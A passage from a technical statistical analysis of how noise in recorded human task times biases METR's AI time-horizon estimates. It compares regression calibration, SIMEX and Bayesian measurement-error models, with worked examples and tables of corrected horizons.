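For the same reason, the stability of the doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows only that the result barely depends on which plausible errors the simulation draws. Noise in the recorded times may already have attenuated METR's trend by a similar amount, about 5% on these figures and more if the noise grows with task length. A simulation that starts from those times may not reveal this attenuation.

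The other two results are about errors that all tasks share. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 4.3 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. For an error that large, METR's typical baseliner would have to be as fast as the top 16% of the intended population, or as slow as the bottom 16%. This is a scenario rather than an estimate, but it is not far-fetched given the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code.

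Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to 1.3 to 2 months of progress. Because this change is in one direction and has a reason behind it, it is better evidence about where the horizons should be than the widening of the intervals. Correcting for random noise has the opposite effect, lowering frontier horizons, so an analyst who applies only one of the two corrections will get the level wrong.

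### Which errors leave the doubling time unchanged

Whether a shared error affects the trend depends on how it varies with task length. Suppose recorded and true times have a straight-line relationship on the log scale, with no random noise:

$$\log(\text{recorded}) = c + k\,\log(\text{true})$$

Every fitted log horizon then equals $c$ plus $k$ times the true log horizon. If $k = 1$, all recorded times are off by the same factor, and the doubling time is unchanged. If $k$ differs from 1, the error grows or shrinks with task length. The slope of the trend line is multiplied by $k$, so the doubling time is divided by $k$, whatever the value of $c$.

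The factor-of-10 error that Kwa and colleagues allowed for would shift their forecast by just under two years at a doubling time of 207 days, and by one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months. They had more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon because the sampling errors are highly correlated between AIs. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every AI looks better.

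Kwa and colleagues' paper includes a likely case of $k$ above 1. They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug fixes from open-source projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench times are guesses at how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggested that these guesses may understate an outside contractor's time more on the easier fixes than on the harder ones.

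To explain the whole gap, $k$ would have to be about 2, so that each true doubling appears as two. Tasks recorded at 15 minutes and 4 hours are four doublings apart. With $k$ = 2 they would really be two doublings apart, so if the 4-hour figure is right, the 15-minute fixes take a contractor an hour. That is possible, since contractors took more than four times as long as maintainers on METR's code. But the understatement would have to disappear on the harder fixes, so it may explain only part of the gap.

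Errors can also begin at a particular task length, for instance where guesses replace timed baselines. Suppose METR's recorded times are right up to 8 hours and twice too long beyond that. If the true horizon of a developer's AIs goes from 4 hours to 16, it doubles twice, which takes 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The recorded horizon goes from 4 hours to 32, so the doubling time appears to be 2.4 months. Once all new AIs have horizons above 8 hours, their horizons are all overstated by the same factor, and the measured doubling time returns to 3.6 months. The measured trend would speed up and then slow down, even though actual progress was steady.

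## Correcting with the ordinary fit: regression calibration and SIMEX

An analyst who knows the variance of the timing noise can remove much of the bias it causes without building a new statistical model. Regression calibration adjusts the recorded times once and then runs the usual fit. SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation) runs the usual fit many times on data with added noise and uses the trend in the results to estimate what the fit would give without noise.

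### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each recorded time with the average true time of tasks recorded at that length. If $w_i$ is the log of task $i$'s recorded time and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its noise, the replacement is

$$\hat x_i = \mu + r_i\,(w_i - \mu), \qquad r_i = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

The noise variance is $\sigma^2/n_i$ for a task with $n_i$ successful baselines and $\sigma_g^2$ for a task whose time was estimated, so $r_i$ is closer to 1 for tasks that more people have completed. The analyst uses the average recorded log time as $\mu$ and gets $\sigma_x^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the recorded log times.

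The table applies METR's noise levels to a few invented tasks. As in the worked example, true times average 8 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 doublings.

| Recorded time | Source | $r_i$ | Time used in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | four baselines | 0.98 | 29 min |
| 2 h | two baselines | 0.96 | 1 h 48 min |
| 8 h | one baseline | 0.93 | 5.9 h |
| 8 h | estimate | 0.87 | 4.8 h |
| 10 h | estimate | 0.87 | 5.8 h |
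| 30 h | estimate | 0.87 | 15 h |

The adjustment can change the order of tasks. The estimated 10-hour task ends up slightly shorter than the 8-hour task that someone completed.

The probit formulas show which part of the bias this removes. In terms of the calibrated time, the AI's success rate is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \hat x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,(h - \hat x)}{\sqrt{1 + b^2 r\sigma_u^2}}\right)$$

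The rate is 50% when $\hat x = h$, so the fit now gives the right 50% horizon. For the frontier AI, it falls from 12 hours to the true 6.9. The square root remains, so the slope is still too shallow, rising from 0.36 to 0.41 when the true value is 0.5. As a result, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 39 minutes, further from the true 2 hours 9 minutes than the naive estimate of 2 hours 22 minutes. The outward push and the flattening nearly cancelled in the naive estimate, but regression calibration removes all of the push and only part of the flattening.

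Regression calibration in effect turns classical error into Berkson error, because true times scatter evenly around the calibrated ones with variance $r\sigma_u^2$. If that variance is the same for every task, the analyst can recover the slope as well:

$$b = \frac{b_{\text{cal}}}{\sqrt{1 - b_{\text{cal}}^2\, r\sigma_u^2}}$$

Here $b_{\text{cal}}$ is the slope from the fit to calibrated times. Putting in the unrounded value of 0.409 gives back 0.5. When tasks have different noise levels, no single factor is exact.

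In the previous section, shrunken random draws made without using the AI's results left the 50% horizon at 12 hours. Regression calibration doesn't use the results either, but it uses each task's expected time instead of a random draw around it. The random part of a draw adds new noise to the fit, which brings back the bias.

The choice of $\mu$ can matter more than the noise level. Since METR mainly guesses the times of long tasks, a guess should shrink toward the average for guessed tasks. Suppose the true times of those tasks average 8 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, which makes $r$ about 0.5. A 30-hour guess still becomes 15 hours, but an 8-hour guess stays at 8 instead of falling to 4.8, and a 4-hour guess rises to 5.7 instead of falling to 2.6. An AI whose horizon lies among these tasks would get a much smaller correction, or none.

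### How SIMEX works

SIMEX avoids that choice because it needs no model of how true times are distributed. Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, proposed it for cases where the analyst knows the noise variance or has a good estimate of it. Applied to a time horizon, the steps are:

1. Fit the success curve to the recorded times and note the log horizon.
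2. Choose a noise multiplier $\lambda$. Add to each task's log time a random normal error with variance $\lambda\sigma_i^2$, and refit the curve.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with new random errors, and average the log horizons.
4. Do the same for several other values of $\lambda$.
5. Fit a curve to the averages as a function of $\lambda$, with the original fit as the point at $\lambda = 0$.
6. Extend the curve to $\lambda = -1$ and read off the corrected log horizon.

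The total noise variance in step 2 is $(1+\lambda)\sigma_i^2$, which is twice the original at $\lambda = 1$ and zero at $\lambda = -1$. We can't add negative noise variance, so the last step has to extrapolate to $\lambda = -1$. *The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models* (Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll, 2003) gives 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 as the typical values of $\lambda$. The accompanying software refits the model 50 times at each value by default, and it can take the median of the refits to protect against a single failed one.

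A small example shows why $\lambda = -1$ gives the right answer. Suppose we want the square of a true value $x$ but have only the noisy measurement $w$. On average, $w^2$ exceeds $x^2$ by $\sigma_u^2$. Adding more noise with variance $\lambda\sigma_u^2$ and averaging over it gives $w^2 + \lambda\sigma_u^2$, a straight line in $\lambda$. At $\lambda = -1$ the line equals $w^2 - \sigma_u^2$, whose average is $x^2$. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, prove the same result for any sufficiently smooth function of a measurement with normal noise. They assume the analyst knows the noise variance and the exact form of the curve in $\lambda$.

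For the 50% horizon, the probit model supplies that form. With noise variance $(1+\lambda)\sigma_u^2$, the reliability ratio becomes $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2 + (1+\lambda)\sigma_u^2)$. The naive log horizon is $\mu + (h-\mu)/r$, so

$$w^*(\lambda) = \mu + (h - \mu)\left(1 + (1+\lambda)\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right)$$

This is a straight line in $\lambda$ that reaches $h$ at $\lambda = -1$, the same answer as regression calibration. Since the log horizon changes linearly, the horizon itself changes exponentially. In the worked example, each unit of $\lambda$ adds 0.80 doublings and so multiplies the frontier AI's horizon by 1.74:

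| $\lambda$ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 6.9 h | 12 h | 15.8 h | 20.9 h | 27.6 h | 36.4 h |

### Choosing the extrapolation curve

Extrapolating the horizons in this table with the wrong curve gives a bad result. A straight line fitted to the hours from $\lambda = 0$ to 2 gives $-1.7$ hours at $\lambda = -1$, and a quadratic gives 9.9 hours. Only the exponential gives 6.9 hours. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) likewise states that the success of SIMEX depends on the right extrapolation curve.

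The exponential is only approximate for the 80% horizon, which also depends on the slope. In the worked example, it gives a value about 4% too low.

Analysts usually apply SIMEX to a regression slope and extrapolate with a quadratic. Hardin and colleagues made the quadratic the default in their software because it is numerically stable and its corrections are conservative. For a straight-line regression, the exact curve is $a/(\lambda + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Their software also offers a curve of this form, but they warn that it is often unstable. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) prefers the quadratic to a straight line, which leaves a bias of order $\sigma_u^4$. If the noise is small, halving its standard deviation therefore cuts that bias by a factor of about 16.

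Stefanski and Cook expect a quadratic to correct too little, because its curvature is constant while the true curve usually bends more sharply as $\lambda$ approaches −1. They recommend keeping $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, since a wider range makes the shortfall worse. For a straight-line regression, we can calculate its size by fitting a quadratic to the exact attenuated slopes at the five usual values of $\lambda$:

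| Reliability ratio | Naive slope, as a share of the true slope | After SIMEX with a quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 88% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 33% | 54% |

A task suite whose times run from seconds to days has a reliability ratio near the top of this table, so the quadratic would distort its slopes only slightly. A suite limited to tasks of several hours could have one near the middle.

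### Standard errors

The usual standard errors are too small for a SIMEX estimate because they ignore the uncertainty that the correction adds. At each $\lambda$, Stefanski and Cook take the average variance from the ordinary fits and subtract the variance of the estimates across the noisy datasets. They then extrapolate the difference to $\lambda = -1$. The variance across datasets is zero at $\lambda = 0$ and grows with $\lambda$, so it extrapolates to a negative number, and subtracting it widens the interval. The R package *simex*, by Lederer and Seibold, reports a variance of this kind.

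METR's tasks come in families, so the variances from an ordinary logistic fit are already too small. A bootstrap over families avoids this, but the analyst has to run all of SIMEX on every bootstrap sample. With 1,000 samples, four noise levels and 200 noisy datasets at each level, that is 800,000 fits per AI. This is less work than it seems, since Hardin and colleagues ran about 40,000 logistic fits on data from 3,145 people in roughly six minutes on a computer from 2003. The analyst should also re-estimate the noise variance in each bootstrap sample to include its uncertainty.

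### Tests against a known truth

In *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, Nab and Groenwold tested both corrections on simulated data, where the true slope is known. They generated 5,000 datasets in each of many scenarios modelled on two medical studies, and gave both methods the correct noise variance. The median bias of the corrected slope was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope 95% of the time for regression calibration, but only 85% of the time for SIMEX in the median scenario. With 10,000 people in the sample, SIMEX's coverage fell to about 50%, because more data narrowed the interval around a biased estimate.

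Quadratic extrapolation seems to explain most of this bias. In Nab and Groenwold's standard logistic scenario, the reliability ratio was 0.33 and SIMEX's estimates were 45% to 48% too low, close to the 46% shortfall calculated above for that reliability. When the reliability ratio was at least 0.8, the bias in their logistic scenarios was close to zero. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about quadratic extrapolation when the measurements are very noisy.

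Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, reached a different ranking. They gave simulated data to teams of statisticians who did not know the true curves, and compared the estimates with the truth over 1,500 datasets. The teams had expected SIMEX to do worse than regression calibration, but it did best overall. The figures below are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, when the teams combined each correction with penalised splines, a kind of flexible curve:

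| True shape of log odds against exposure | SIMEX | Regression calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| J-shape | 5.9 | 85.7 |
| Flat, then rising steeply above the median | 5.1 | 26.5 |
| Levelling off | 14.1 | 10.3 |

METR's curve is a straight line in log odds against log time, and for that shape the two methods did about equally well. Among curves that bend, SIMEX was far more accurate for the J-shape and the steep rise, but regression calibration was better for the curve that levels off. Nguyen and Fithian's curve of AI difficulty against human time also bends, but its flat stretch is in the middle, unlike in any of these shapes, so the comparison doesn't show which correction suits it better.

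Pointwise SIMEX was the most accurate version in this comparison. It extrapolates the height of the fitted curve separately at each position on the axis, whereas ordinary SIMEX extrapolates the curve's coefficients. For an AI, the analyst would correct the predicted log odds of success at 1 hour, 2 hours, 4 hours and so on, join the corrected points, and read off both horizons.

SIMEX can also help when the reliability ratio is itself uncertain. *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* found this in genetic studies that use inherited variants to investigate the causes of disease. Dividing the naive effect by the estimated reliability gave unstable results because the estimate was sometimes close to zero, and SIMEX was more reliable. A task suite with a wide range of lengths is unlikely to have this problem.

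### SIMEX on METR's data

Barry applied SIMEX to every AI in METR's January 2026 suite. The added noise followed the measured levels: a variance of $0.78^2/n$ in natural logarithms for a task with $n$ successful baselines, $1.05^2$ for an estimated time, and zero for the 66 very short tasks. At each $\lambda$, Barry created 200 noisy datasets, refitted the curves and fitted an exponential to the ratio of noisy to published horizon:

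$$\frac{H(\lambda)}{H(0)} = e^{\kappa\lambda}, \qquad H(-1) = H(0)\,e^{-\kappa}$$

With METR's standard logistic curve, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The two 50% horizons, in minutes, give a coefficient of $\kappa = \ln(719/458)$, or about 0.45, so each extra dose of noise multiplied this AI's 50% horizon by about 1.57.

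The normal model predicts a smaller correction. If every task had the suite's average noise variance of about 0.9 squared doublings, a 12-hour horizon would fall by 21%. In METR's data, the noise is concentrated in the long tasks near this AI's horizon, and few tasks are long enough to constrain the slope of its curve. These two features could explain the difference.

The correction made little difference to 50% horizons for AIs released before Claude Opus 4.5, so it mainly lowers the end of the trend line, which makes recent progress look slower. For Opus 4.6, the reduction equals about 85 days of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The correction raised 80% horizons more consistently across AIs, and Barry's rough judgement is that they should be about 20% higher.

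Barry repeated the calculation for Opus 4.6 with other curves. The "reliability ceiling" is a logistic curve whose predicted success rate is capped at 99.5%, and the Weibull curve comes from survival analysis. The uncorrected figures follow from Barry's percentages.

| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
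| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Local regression | – | none | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min |

Among the first four curves, the highest 50% horizon is 44% above the lowest before the correction and 15% above it afterwards. This convergence is some evidence that the curves disagreed partly because the same noise affected them differently. Leaving out METR's public tasks still changes the horizon more than the choice of curve does. On the private tasks alone, the corrected horizons range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes.

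The correction barely changes the common-slope curve, but this may be because of how Barry applied it. The 50% and 80% horizons both fall by 6%, or by 3% on the private tasks. The ratio between them depends only on the slope, so the slope must have stayed almost the same as Barry added noise. A refitted slope should have become shallower. If Barry kept the common slope at its original value, the 6% excludes any bias from noise flattening the slope, and the corrected 80% horizon is probably too low. When each AI has its own slope, the correction raises the slope for Opus 4.6 from about 0.59 to 0.77 in natural logarithms, most of the way to the common slope of 0.84.

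Local regression, which fits a separate weighted line around each task length, failed for the 50% horizon. On some of the noisy datasets, the fitted success rate never dropped to 50%, so those datasets had no horizon to include in the average. Discarding them would bias the result, because they are the datasets where noise lengthened the horizon most. The analyst could instead take the median, counting each missing horizon as longer than any other, provided fewer than half are missing. Pointwise SIMEX would avoid the problem in the simulation step, since every noisy curve has a fitted success rate at every length within the suite.

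Zhao also applied SIMEX to AI evaluations to correct the distance, in doublings, between an AI's ordinary success curve and its curve for succeeding twice in a row. The correction used Barry's noise levels and a straight-line extrapolation. For leading AIs in the January suite, it reduced the median distance from 0.516 to 0.430, which means that requiring two successes shortens the horizon by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.43.

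### How uncertain the correction is

Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% in frontier AIs' 50% horizons. This range matches the spread of the simulations for Opus 4.6. The top of that spread is a 150% increase, which takes a 60% cut to undo. METR's recorded times contain one particular set of errors, and nobody knows where in the spread its effect lies. The 200 simulated datasets already determine the *average* effect to within a few percent, so running more would hardly narrow the range.

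The correction to the log horizon is proportional to the assumed noise variance, so any error in that variance causes a proportional error in the correction. If nearly all of the effect on Opus 4.6 comes from estimated times, the corrected horizon is 8 hours 40 minutes when the standard deviation of an estimate's error is 0.89, and 6 hours 20 minutes when it is 1.25, the value Korenblit used. The 0.89 applies if Barry's 1.05 still includes noise from the baselines. Korenblit found that raising the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.25 changed little in a Bayesian refit of METR's data, but that model also tied each AI's ability to its release date, which would steady the estimates.

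To include this uncertainty, Nab and Groenwold suggest choosing a plausible range for the noise variance, drawing many values from it, applying the correction with each, and reporting the spread of the results. In their blood pressure example, the slopes from regression calibration rose steadily with the assumed variance, from 1.75 to 2.38. The slopes from SIMEX ranged from 1.43 to 1.88 with no clear pattern, because random variation between simulations hid the effect of the assumed variance. Using the same random errors for every assumed variance, or simulating many more datasets, would reduce that variation.

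The noise may also vary between tasks that METR timed in the same way. Barry's model gives every baseline the same variance, although people's times differ far more on some tasks than on others. According to *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021), empirical SIMEX can handle unequal variances when each item has repeated measurements. But two or three successes per task give only a very rough estimate of that task's variance.

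SIMEX adds normal noise, but Korenblit found that baseliners' log times have a heavy right tail. If the original errors are not normal, the added ones have a different shape, and extrapolating to zero variance doesn't exactly cancel the original errors. Sedki and colleagues simulated some datasets with errors from a shifted gamma distribution, whose skewness of about 1.15 is close to the 1.09 in METR's baselines, and SIMEX still did best overall. But that distribution has an excess kurtosis of only 2, against 8.2 for the baselines, so these simulations do not test SIMEX on tails as heavy as METR's. *Nonparametric Simulation Extrapolation for Measurement Error Models* calls corrections that rely on normal errors undesirable for such data.

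Berkson error is a more serious problem, because SIMEX then corrects a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose all the noise of 1.5 doublings is Berkson error, so the frontier AI's fitted horizon of 6.9 hours is already right. Adding noise to the recorded times still creates classical error, so the horizon still rises with $\lambda$. Extrapolating to $\lambda = -1$ cuts it to 3.6 hours, and regression calibration gives the same wrong answer. As Zhao points out, a rising SIMEX curve therefore can't be used to distinguish the two types of error.

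Most of the noise in METR's long tasks comes from expert estimates, and Barry treated all of that noise as classical error. If the experts had already pulled their extreme guesses toward typical values, most of the 36% reduction could disappear. An analyst can measure how much the reduction depends on the classical assumption by running SIMEX twice, once adding noise to every task and once adding it only to the tasks with timed baselines.

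## Bayesian models that treat the true time as unknown

SIMEX and regression calibration keep METR's success curve and adjust either the times that go into it or the horizon that comes out. A Bayesian model treats each task's true time as unknown and estimates it together with the noise and the AIs' success curves. The computer draws thousands of sets of values for all the unknowns, and values that better fit the data and the analyst's prior assumptions come up more often. Each set implies a horizon for every AI, so the spread of those horizons includes the uncertainty about task times that METR's bootstrap omits.

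Richardson and Gilks set out this approach for epidemiology in 1993. They combined three models: how disease depends on true exposure, how measurements depend on true exposure, and how true exposure varies between people. Paul Gustafson's 2003 textbook on measurement error and misclassification develops the Bayesian method further, including for problems where the data can't determine every parameter. When the method is applied to a time horizon, a task's true human time replaces exposure and the AI's success or failure replaces disease.

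### Building the model

Let $x_i$ be the base-2 logarithm of task $i$'s true time, so that one unit is one doubling. The model starts with a distribution of true times over tasks:

$$x_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_x^2)$$

This layer shrinks extreme recorded times toward the average, as regression calibration does. The tasks whose times METR estimates are mainly long ones, so the analyst can give them their own mean and spread. The recorded times identify $\mu$ and $\sigma_x$ once the share of their spread due to noise is known.

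The timing layer describes each baseline $y_{ik}$ and each estimate $g_i$, also in base-2 logs:

$$y_{ik} \sim N(x_i, \sigma^2), \qquad g_i \sim N(x_i + \delta, \sigma_g^2)$$

The model uses each baseline separately instead of combining them into a geometric mean, and if a task has both baselines and an estimate, it uses all of them. The shift $\delta$ allows for experts who guess too long or too short on average. Repeated baselines identify $\sigma$, and tasks with both baselines and an estimate identify $\sigma_g$ and $\delta$. The times that METR takes from quality-assurance tests need their own shift and variance, since a tester may already know the solution. If experts adjust their extreme guesses, so that the error is Berkson, the analyst can reverse the second formula and let $x_i$ scatter around $g_i$. With SIMEX, the analyst can only leave these tasks out of the noise simulation.

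The next layer gives each task a difficulty for AIs:

$$d_i = x_i + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2)$$

The residual $v_i$ is the difficulty offset defined earlier. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty and that offsets vary equally at all lengths. Zhao likewise assumes that the distribution of difficulty doesn't change with task length. Nguyen and Fithian relax both assumptions by replacing $x_i$ with a flexible curve and letting the spread vary with length. They also add a second residual that all tasks in a family share. Their model has no timing layer, however, so if they find that difficulty varies more among long tasks, the cause could be noisier guesses of human time.

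Finally, AI $j$ passes a run on task $i$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta_j(h_j - d_i)\big)$$

where $h_j$ is the log of its 50% horizon. This layer treats runs as independent once the difficulty is known, which is doubtful because an AI can be unusually good or bad at one particular task. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this with a correlation $\rho$ between an AI's runs on the same task. With $n$ runs, the effective number is $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, so six runs count as only 1.7 if $\rho$ is 0.5. Without the correlation, the model would be too sure of each task's difficulty.

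The marginal 80% horizon is the true time at which the success rate, averaged over $v_i$, is 80%.

### Why one recorded time per task is not enough

Suppose each task has a single recorded time $w$, and so many AIs have attempted it that their results fix its difficulty exactly. They fix it only on an arbitrary scale, as a score $s = \kappa(x + v)$, where $\kappa$ is the unknown number of score units per doubling of human time. If all the distributions are normal, three numbers hold all the information about the remaining quantities:

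$$\operatorname{var}(w) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_u^2, \qquad \operatorname{cov}(w,s) = \kappa\,\sigma_x^2, \qquad \operatorname{var}(s) = \kappa^2(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_v^2)$$

There are four unknowns and only three equations. The analyst can assume no timing noise and explain all the scatter with difficulty offsets, or assume no offsets and explain it all with timing noise. The worked example, with 1.5 doublings of each, allows the following:

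| Assumed timing noise | Implied difficulty offsets | 50% horizon of the frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 doublings | 12 h |
| 1.5 doublings | 1.5 doublings | 6.9 h |
| 2.1 doublings | None | 4.2 h |

All three rows fit the data equally well, and more tasks or more AIs would not distinguish them, so the choice between 4.2 and 12 hours depends on the prior. If true times are far from normally distributed, the shape of the data gives some extra information, but using it requires modeling the shape of the noise exactly right. Moss, who had one averaged time per task, expected this problem and wrote in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the results of a timing layer built on such data would depend heavily on the prior.

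A second baseline on each task adds the missing equation. Two people's errors are independent, so the covariance between their log times is $\sigma_x^2$. Dividing $\operatorname{cov}(w,s)$ by $\sigma_x^2$ gives $\kappa$, and the other unknowns follow. If the noise is the same on every task, only some tasks need two baselines, because those tasks determine $\sigma$ for the rest.

In the worked example, AI difficulty scatters around the value predicted from recorded time by 1.7 doublings for tasks with two baselines and by 2.1 doublings for tasks whose time METR estimated. If offsets vary equally in both groups, the extra scatter comes from the estimates. That assumption is questionable when METR estimates the time because nobody finished the task.

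### How AI results change a task's human time

In a joint fit, the AIs' results also affect the estimates of the true human times, which statisticians call feedback. If even weak AIs solve a task recorded at 16 hours, the recorded time is more likely to be an overestimate, so the model infers a shorter true time.

Let $m_i$ be the average true log time given only the timing data, and $V_i$ its variance. If the AIs' results fix the difficulty $d_i$, the revised average is

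$$\hat x_i = m_i + K_i\,(d_i - m_i), \qquad K_i = \frac{V_i}{V_i + \sigma_v^2}$$

The weight $K_i$ is large when the timing is poor and small when tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose AIs find a task recorded at 16 hours as easy as an average one-hour task:

| Source of the 16 hours | Timing data alone | With AI results | With AI results, no residual in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
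| Estimate | 8.9 h | 3.2 h | 1 h |
| Four baselines | 14.6 h | 10.5 h | 1 h |

Without a residual, the AIs' results override the times of four people who each took about 16 hours, and the estimate of human time then just measures AI difficulty. A residual allows the task to be long for people and easy for AIs, but the estimated residual is the right size only if $\sigma_v$ is right, which again requires repeated baselines.

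Using the AIs' results to inform estimates of each task's true time is legitimate when the goal is to estimate how success depends on true time. The model estimates the general relation between time and success from the other tasks, then applies it to the task in question using Bayes' rule. This feedback is also necessary, since drawing true times without the AIs' results leaves the frontier AI's horizon at 12 hours instead of 6.9.

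Using the revised times to show that human time predicts AI success is circular. Nguyen and Fithian require human time to predict AI success as one of their criteria for a meaningful time horizon. In the worked example, the correlation between AI difficulty and human time is 0.88 for recorded times and 0.94 for true times. For the revised averages $\hat x_i$ it is 0.97, which is too high because these averages already include the AI difficulty. Full draws of the true times would give 0.94 if the model is right, but someone testing the model can't assume that it is.

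Differential error causes a similar problem. If a faulty scoring program rejects every correct solution, no AI passes, and the model's estimate of how long the task takes people is too high. If AIs have memorised a public task, the estimate is too low.

METR's standard model fits each AI separately, so a new release can't change an older AI's horizon on the same tasks. In a joint fit, a new AI's results change the estimated task times and therefore every earlier horizon. A few strong AIs with similar training and strengths could lower the estimated times of the tasks they do well on.

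### Cutting the feedback

An analyst can prevent the AIs' results from influencing the estimated human times by fitting the timing layer first, without those results. The analyst then draws sets of true times from that fit and estimates the success curves for each set, without updating the times. Cutting the feedback this way keeps AI results on broken or memorised tasks from distorting the estimated human times, and it keeps those estimates independent of which AIs METR tests.

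However, the attenuation returns, because the second stage draws times without using whether the AI succeeded. The attenuation is small for well-timed tasks, since the reliability ratio is about 0.96 with two baselines, but large where most times are guesses. Replacing each task's draws with their average, as in regression calibration, removes the bias in the 50% horizon but leaves the slope too shallow.

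Cutting the feedback is therefore more useful for checking the data than for estimating the final horizon. The analyst can run the model with and without the feedback and list the tasks whose estimated times change most. Reviewers can then check those tasks for scoring faults, leaked solutions or careless estimates. They can also check some tasks whose times did not change, because selective rechecking creates differential error.

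### Failed attempts

The timing layer can also include failed attempts as censored times. Someone who stops at log time $q$ contributes this term to the likelihood:

$$P(y_{ik} > q \mid x_i) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{q - x_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Counting unfinished attempts has the largest effect on tasks that METR now gives an estimated time. For example, a task with a 10-hour estimate has an average true time of 5.8 hours based on the timing data alone. If one person's noise is METR's 0.78 in natural logarithms, that average rises to about 19 hours when three people each worked for 8 hours without finishing, and to 9.5 hours when all three stopped after 2 hours. Standard practice discards these attempts, so the recorded time is 10 hours in either case.

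The formula assumes that the stopping point is unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR mostly cut people off at about eight hours, but also allowed them to drop tasks on which they were making no headway and gave them an incentive to do so. The eight-hour limit fits the assumption well because it did not depend on people's progress. But if the three people who stopped after 2 hours left because they were making no headway, 9.5 hours would be too low.

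A better model would treat the ways of failing separately. It could let the chance of dropping a task depend on the remaining time, and include a share of people who would never finish. A wrong submission after 20 minutes is a third case, because the person thought they had finished. This model would need a record of why each attempt ended. It would also raise again the question of whether people who could never finish belong to the intended population.

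A joint fit that includes failures can also correct $\sigma$ for the slow people who are missing from the successful times. In its March analysis, METR lists the use of failed baselines among the changes it left for later because they would require a different kind of model.

### Priors and checks

A correction to METR's method shows how much a prior can matter. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on the square of the slope $\beta$. This is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, which assumes that task length hardly affects success. The penalty had a stronger effect than METR intended. It made every curve shallower, and removing it lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

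A Bayesian analyst would normally centre the prior on the average slope and let the data determine how far each AI departs from it. Barry tried this in METR's March analysis by pulling each AI's slope toward the average. Predictions for hidden task families improved as the pull grew stronger, and were best when all AIs shared one slope. In METR's data, a prior that allows large differences in slope therefore mostly adds noise to the horizons.

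The prior for $\sigma_g$ needs the most care, because many long tasks have no timing data other than estimates. Barry reported that 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the baselines. If the errors are normal in natural logarithms, this implies a standard deviation of 1.3, before subtracting the baselines' own noise. Barry later measured a standard deviation of 1.05, which would put about 70% of estimates within a factor of 3. The prior should cover both values, and the analyst should report how the horizons change between them.

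To check the fitted model, the analyst simulates new datasets from it and compares them with the real one. Each layer has a natural test:

- For timing, the simulated baselines should vary as much within a task as the real ones, with as many very slow attempts.
- For difficulty, the AIs' results should not shift the times of long tasks mainly in one direction. If they do, the estimates may be biased, or the relation between time and difficulty may not be a straight line.
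- For outcomes, an AI's runs on a task should all agree as often as in METR's data, where they do so 83% of the time.

These checks can reveal a bad model, but they can't distinguish between the rows of the earlier table, because all the rows predict the same data. The analyst has to vary the prior to see the uncertainty about which row is right.

### Barry's model

Barry's Bayesian version of METR's model calculates horizons only for tasks with timed baselines. It gave leading AIs 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and 50% horizons that were often somewhat longer. Barry attributed part of the increase to data selection and said that most of the results lay within the uncertainty bounds.

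Agreement within those bounds is a weak test because the bounds are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before Barry made the comparison, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon twice as long would still fall well within that interval.

The factor of 2 also does not measure timing noise. Barry made the comparison before METR removed the slope penalty, which had generally lowered 80% horizons, so some of the gap was an error in METR's figures. Changing the shape of the success curve could explain more of the gap, since that alone can double a recent AI's 80% horizon. Tasks with timed baselines are also ones that somebody managed to finish, which may make them easier for AIs than other tasks of the same length.

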